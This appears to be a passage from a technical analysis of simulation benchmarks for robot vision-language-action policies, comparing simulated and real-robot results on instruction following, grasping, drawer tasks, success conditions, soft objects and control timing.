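The image doesn't show which version of the instruction applies, and each version is used in half of the rollouts. Park and colleagues used a scripted robot to confirm that all three tasks are possible.

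The benchmark is designed so that success requires following the instruction, but the table lists task success and instruction following separately. A spoon on the wrong half of the towel still counts as task success. The first number in each cell is the task success rate, and the second is the share of those successes in which the robot also followed the instruction. Each row combines five VLA policies.

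| Version of the policies | Path | Grasp | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoints | 14.2% / 0% | 55.0% / 54.5% | 50.8% / 52.5% |
| Retrained on ordinary instructions | 8.3% / 0% | 50.0% / 46.7% | 23.3% / 46.4% |
| Retrained on detailed instructions | 20.8% / 0% | 42.5% / 35.3% | 37.5% / 44.4% |

In the grasping and placing tasks, the published policies followed the instruction about half of the time, the rate expected if they ignored it. Only 30% of grasping rollouts and 27% of placing rollouts both succeeded and followed the instruction (our calculation). A developer who looked only at task success rates would think these policies were about twice as good as they are.

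In the path task, none of the 52 successful rollouts followed the instruction. Park and colleagues give 50% as the chance level for every task, but this result would be practically impossible if chance were 50% here. The layout probably explains it. One part of the barrier always stands between the carrot and the plate, so the usual direct movement crosses that part whichever side the instruction names. No policy successfully changed its route, but the scores don't show whether the policies understood the instruction.

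Park and colleagues also tested whether advice helps on the four standard WidowX tasks. They collected 684 failed rollouts from the five published policies and had a language model watch each one and write a correction, such as moving the gripper further to the right before closing it. A manual check of 50 corrections, including some for the retrained policies, found that 44 identified the real cause of the failure. They then reran each failure from the same starting state:

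| What changed in the second attempt | Failures that became successes |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 20.9% |
| Added the correction | 10.2% |
| Added the opposite of the correction | 8.2% |
| Added a neutral sentence asking the robot to succeed | 19.7% |

Good advice led to about half as many recoveries as the neutral sentence, and only slightly more than advice to do the opposite. The last three rows use the same seed and differ only in the added sentence, so its content must have affected the policies, even though they couldn't make use of it.

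The likely cause is the training data. Each recorded demonstration usually comes with one instruction for the whole task, so training does little to connect particular words with particular movements. Park and colleagues retrained the policies with sentences describing each stage of the movement. After that, the policies moved in the direction specified by a correction 84% of the time, compared with 53% after retraining on ordinary instructions and about 50% by chance. But they still didn't follow the SIMPLER-IN instructions, which refer to object parts and near or far sides that the training sentences rarely mentioned.

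### Matching real-robot trials

The 2024 correlation would be good evidence for these benchmarks if simulated and real robots responded the same way to the new instructions. Paired trials could show this, but each benchmark is justified in other ways.

| Benchmark | Matching real-robot trials | Why its creators consider simulation suitable |
|---|---|---|
| INT-ACT | None | SimplerEnv was designed to match real performance closely |
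| SimplerEnv-Instruct | No paired comparison among its stated contributions | It is reproducible and draws on a large real-world dataset |
| SIMPLER-IN | None | No argument that scores carry over to real robots |

Fang and colleagues call SimplerEnv an ideal testbed because of its match with reality, but they acknowledge that INT-ACT inherits SimplerEnv's differences from the real world, and they list real-robot tests as future work. Yang and colleagues do report real-world results for InstructVLA. These can support the policy, but would validate the benchmark only if several policies attempted matching tasks in both settings. Park and colleagues make the most limited claim, that their path results measure instruction-following rather than realistic manipulation, since a real transparent barrier would often be partly visible.

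Anyone who uses these scores to predict real performance therefore has to assume that the 2024 correlation carries over. That assumption is especially big for INT-ACT and SIMPLER-IN because both use the WidowX, and the original WidowX trials covered only four fixed instructions and three policies, none of them a VLA policy.

Even the scores on the original tasks have changed. In the 2024 simulations, Octo-Small averaged 29.5% on the four WidowX tasks and Octo-Base averaged 16.0%. In INT-ACT's run of the same tasks, they averaged 5.2% and 8.3%, so their order is reversed and no longer matches the 2024 real trials. The gap between the two INT-ACT averages could be noise, but Octo-Small's fall from 29.5% to 5.2% is too large to be noise (our calculation). Something in the setup must differ, so we can't assume the 2024 correlation holds for the new version without checking.

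It is still reasonable to take the benchmarks' negative results seriously, because a policy receives exactly the same text in simulation as on a real robot. If it ignores half of a sentence in simulation because its training never made that half useful, it will probably do so on the real robot too. This argument is weaker when the policy has to connect a word to an object, because it may recognise a real sponge but not a simulated one. The argument also doesn't show that simulation can rank policies by how well they follow instructions.

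A basic real-robot check wouldn't take many trials. Suppose a can and a sponge lie on a table, and 12 instructions name the can and 12 name the sponge. A policy that chose at random would reach for the named object 18 or more times in only about one set of 24 trials in 90 (our calculation). A policy that follows instructions reliably would easily reach that score. Running the same test on several policies, both in simulation and on the robot, would directly compare how they respond to words. The test would count the choice of object even when the grasp fails.

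## Which policy behaviours a success rate leaves out

Operators stopped RT-1 (Begin)'s real drawer trials after two attempts because they feared damaging the robot, so the 0.000 that Li and colleagues report is a placeholder. The same checkpoint scored 0.139 in simulation. By our calculation, it closed a drawer in 30 of 108 rollouts and never opened one.

A developer would conclude from RT-1 (Begin)'s simulated drawer score that the policy is weak, but not that it is dangerous. Octo-Base also scores low on the simulated drawers, at 0.227, yet its real scores are consistent with a full set of 54 trials. RT-1 (Begin) itself was safe enough to run on other tasks, where its real scores are consistent with all 75 trials with the can and all 60 trials of moving objects. The operators were worried about running this particular policy next to a cabinet, and a success rate doesn't record that concern.

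### What the placeholder does to the drawer scores

Even if both real attempts failed, the true success rate could be as high as 78% (at 95% confidence, our calculation). That is hardly plausible for a policy this poorly trained, but it shows how little two attempts can establish. We recalculated the drawer results without RT-1 (Begin):

| Drawer scores | r, all six policies | r, without RT-1 (Begin) | MMRV, all six policies | MMRV, without RT-1 (Begin) |
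|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Matching, open and close | 0.915 | 0.927 | 0.055 | 0.066 |
| Visual Matching, open only | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Visual Matching, close only | 0.768 | 0.72 | 0.123 | 0.148 |
| Variant Aggregation, open and close | 0.737 | 0.627 | 0.321 | 0.252 |

Under Visual Matching, the placeholder makes little difference. RT-1 (Begin) comes last in both the simulated and real results, so it has no rank violations and lowers MMRV slightly by adding a zero to the average. We calculate that if its true real-robot success rate were anywhere between zero and Octo-Base's 33%, MMRV would still be 0.055 and r would be between 0.915 and 0.95.

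Variant Aggregation is more sensitive to the placeholder. Under this method, Octo-Base scores 0.011 on the drawers and RT-1 (Begin) scores 0.069, so both policies get a violation of 0.333. These two violations make up about a third of the MMRV of 0.321, and they depend on a real success rate that nobody measured. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and expect that MMRV would have been lower if the real trials had continued. Removing the placeholder improves MMRV but worsens r, so the drawer results under Variant Aggregation are poor either way.

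RT-1 (Begin) also has a real score of zero on the apple task, which starts with opening the same kind of drawer. The footnote about the stopped trials covers only opening and closing drawers, so it's unclear whether the operators let the policy attempt all 27 apple trials. Excluding RT-1 (Begin) from the apple results would lower r only from 0.969 to 0.96 (our calculation).

### What a success condition checks

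Li and colleagues describe the tasks in words, such as grasping the can and lifting it up, but don't give thresholds for how high the can has to rise or how far a drawer has to open.

One example of such a rule comes from a WidowX drawer scene outside the eight original task families. According to LoongForge's *GR00T-N1.6 SimplerEnv Guide*, the drawer counts as open if its joint position is at least 0.10 and as closed if it is at most 0.04 (probably in metres). The rule depends only on the drawer's position, so a gentle push with the fingertips and a blow with the forearm both count as success if they bring the drawer to 0.04.

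ManiSkill, a simulation framework that also has a version of the WidowX tasks, has an evaluation function that checks whether the scene is currently in a success state. The function can also report a failure state, or extra information such as whether the robot is holding an object. A violent collision would count as a failure only if a developer added a rule for it.

Several kinds of behaviour can disappear behind a plain success rate:

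- **Collisions.** The arm may hit the cabinet on its way to the drawer handle.
- **Excessive force.** A gripper may squeeze an object or press it into the table much harder than necessary.
- **The wrong object.** Without an intention score, dropping the right object and going for the wrong one look like the same failure.
- **Repeated attempts.** A policy that grasps the can on its fourth try gets the same credit as one that grasps it at once.

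How often a policy can retry also depends on the rollout's time limit. The WidowX drawer scene has a registered limit of 120 steps, but LoongForge advises setting it to 300, the value the official evaluation program uses, which gives the policy 60 seconds instead of 24. A policy that scores higher under the longer limit may recover well from its mistakes, or it may just make many of them.

SimplerEnv keeps some of this information. The example script in its documentation prints episode statistics after each rollout. But in the paired trials, Li and colleagues compare only success rates and, on the WidowX, how often the policies grasped the object.

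### Could simulation flag a dangerous policy?

A physics simulator has to calculate contact forces to move objects, so a developer could log how hard the arm presses on the cabinet and flag any policy that exceeds a limit. Choosing the limit would be difficult because the two simulated controllers build up force differently.

If the hand is stuck against a hard surface and the policy keeps commanding it to move 1 cm further, the Google Robot's target stays about 1 cm beyond the surface, because each command starts from the hand's actual position. On the WidowX, each command adds to the previous target, so after five commands, or one second, the target is 5 cm beyond the surface. Each simulated joint then applies about five times as much torque as after the first command, unless it reaches its torque limit (our calculation from the published algorithms).

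The Google Robot's path planning turns erratic commands from a badly trained policy into fairly smooth arm movements. This smoothing is probably realistic, since Li and colleagues checked details of the real controller with people at Google DeepMind. Because of it, a developer checking for dangerous behaviour would learn more from where the hand goes and what it pushes against than from sudden jerks.

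Nobody has shown that these simulated forces match the real ones. System identification matched only the hand's pose. The people recording the demonstrations presumably tried not to ram the furniture, so the recordings contain little evidence about hard collisions. The operators stopped only one policy, so there isn't enough data to test whether any force limit would separate dangerous policies from merely clumsy ones.

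### Grasping agrees better than finishing the task

The WidowX grasp scores are the most direct evidence of how the policies behave during a rollout. Each cell shows the real grasp rate first, then the simulated one.

| Policy | Spoon | Carrot | Green block | Eggplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 0.042 / 0.167 | 0.167 / 0.208 | 0.000 / 0.083 | 0.033 / 0.000 |
| Octo-Base | 0.500 / 0.347 | 0.500 / 0.528 | 0.292 / 0.319 | 0.400 / 0.667 |
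| Octo-Small | 0.542 / 0.778 | 0.208 / 0.278 | 0.583 / 0.403 | 0.700 / 0.875 |
| MMRV | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pearson r | 0.778 | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.995 |

Simulation ranks all three policies correctly by grasp rate on every task, but misranks them by final success on the carrot task. Octo-Base grasps the carrot more often than Octo-Small, which is better at grasping the other three objects. On the real robot, the difference in carrot grasping is about two standard errors (our calculation), so it probably isn't due to chance. A simulator that simply favoured Octo-Small would have ranked these two policies incorrectly on carrot grasping.

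On the block task, RT-1-X and Octo-Base both have a real success rate of zero, but Octo-Base grasped the block in 7 of 24 trials and RT-1-X never did. A developer would need to work on different problems to improve each policy, which the success rates alone don't show. Simulation reproduces the difference in grasping fairly well.

Simulation reproduces the order of the grasp rates more accurately than the rates. Octo-Base grasps the eggplant in 40% of real trials and 67% of simulated ones. On the WidowX, Li and colleagues' Kruskal-Wallis tests found a significant difference between real and simulated results only for eggplant grasping, almost certainly with Octo-Base, which has the largest gap.

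To find out where the error in a success rate comes from, we can split the rate into two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(\text{grasp})\times\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{grasp})$$

If every success included a grasp, the success rate is the grasp rate times the completion rate after a grasp. For Octo-Base and the eggplant, that is 0.400 × 0.583 = 0.233 in reality and 0.667 × 0.646 = 0.431 in simulation. The completion rates are similar, so nearly all of the error comes from grasping. If Octo-Base had grasped the simulated eggplant as rarely as the real one, its simulated success rate would have been about 0.26. Octo-Small shows the same pattern, since after a grasp it finishes the task 62% of the time in reality and 65% in simulation.

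With the carrot, Octo-Base's error comes after the grasp instead, so no single correction for this policy would fix both tasks.

### Similar success rates can come from different failures

Octo-Small's success rates with the spoon look like good agreement, at 42% in reality and 47% in simulation. The grasp scores show that the two results come about differently (our calculation):

| Octo-Small, spoon on towel | Real robot | Simulation |
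|---|---|---|
| Never grasped the spoon | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 72 (22%) |
| Grasped it but didn't finish | 3 of 24 (13%) | 22 of 72 (31%) |
| Succeeded | 10 of 24 (42%) | 34 of 72 (47%) |

Most failures on the real robot are missed grasps, while most failures in simulation happen after the grasp. These differences partly cancel, so the success rates are only five points apart. Someone using the simulated failures to decide what to improve would probably work on placing the spoon, although the policy mostly needs to get better at picking it up on the real robot.

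This example isn't conclusive because the numbers are small. The difference in grasp rates is about 2.2 standard errors if all 72 simulated rollouts count as independent, but they repeat 24 layouts. The difference isn't significant in Li and colleagues' own test. Still, the *SimplerEnv* documentation lists getting hints about failure modes as one use of simulation, and this is one of the few places where the published data can test that use.

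More detailed scoring would make such differences easier to see. The X2Real benchmark divides every task into subtasks. According to the *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), its evaluator records which stages a policy completes, the policy's progress and information about failures. In one example, placing an object earns three points and a further stage earns one.

Scoring by stages still doesn't record how the robot moves. In that example, the robot completes the first stage when the object is near its destination, whether it sets the object down carefully or drops it. The report gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real evaluation scores, which also doesn't measure whether the movements match. Two policies could complete the same stages at the same rate even if one made the robot scrape along the table.

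### The case that simulation captures more than averages

Li and colleagues claim that SimplerEnv also reproduces what they call behaviour modes, citing the tests with changed scenes and with the wrapped robot arm. Prediction error on recorded demonstrations can't provide this information, since the policy never acts in a changed scene.

This is useful evidence about when a policy fails, but every measurement in it is a success rate. A policy might miss the can on the real robot because it misjudges the distance, and in simulation because it doesn't recognise the can, but both failures would appear as the same drop in success rate.

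Li and colleagues compare simulated and real movements only when they tune the controllers, with no policy running. Comparing movements is harder with a running policy because it reacts to each new camera image. A small early difference changes its later commands, so the paths can drift apart even in a good simulator. With the partly random Octo policies, even two real rollouts from the same layout differ. A fair test would therefore run each layout several times on the real robot and check whether simulated paths differ from real ones by more than real ones differ from each other. Counting types of failure, as with the spoon, is easier and doesn't require matching paths.

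### Soft objects

Li and colleagues list their focus on rigid objects as a limitation and leave soft ones to future work. The limitation also affects some objects in their own tasks, because they gave every object a collision shape made of solid convex pieces, which don't bend or compress. That apparently includes the sponge in the move near task and the towel under the spoon.

A real sponge compresses when the gripper closes, which makes a slightly inaccurate grasp more likely to hold. A real towel can bunch up if the hand brushes against it, and an empty drinks can will dent if the gripper squeezes too hard. The simulated can keeps its shape, so a policy that crushes cans looks the same in simulation as one that handles them gently. The tests with different can masses and friction values don't show this difference, since the can stayed rigid in all of them.

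These effects are probably small for the original tasks. They would matter much more for folding clothes or packing soft food, where the change in shape is part of the task.

### Control timing

The simulated Google Robot uses a non-blocking controller, which can accept a new command before the arm finishes its current movement. Li and colleagues note that a planned movement may take longer than the gap between two commands. When it does, the controller drops the rest of the plan and makes a new one from the arm's current position and speed. If a policy commands large steps, the arm therefore completes only part of each step before the next command arrives.

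The simulated WidowX has no such planner and sets each new target immediately. Both controllers start the next command exactly on time.

The simulation leaves out the time a policy takes to compute an action. In the documentation's example script, the program takes a camera image, runs the policy and only then advances the simulation, so the simulated world stands still however long the policy takes. On a real robot, the arm may still be moving during that time, so the action is based on an image that is already out of date.

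For the original tasks, a delay between image and command may do little harm, because cans and drawers mostly stay still until the robot touches them. It could matter more during a grasp, when the object moves with the hand, or if the object starts rolling. Li and colleagues didn't test the effect of this delay.

Slow inference has become a more practical concern with newer VLA policies, some of which have billions of parameters. If a policy needs half a second per decision and outputs one command at a time, the simulated WidowX still receives five commands per second of simulated time, while a real one receives at most two.
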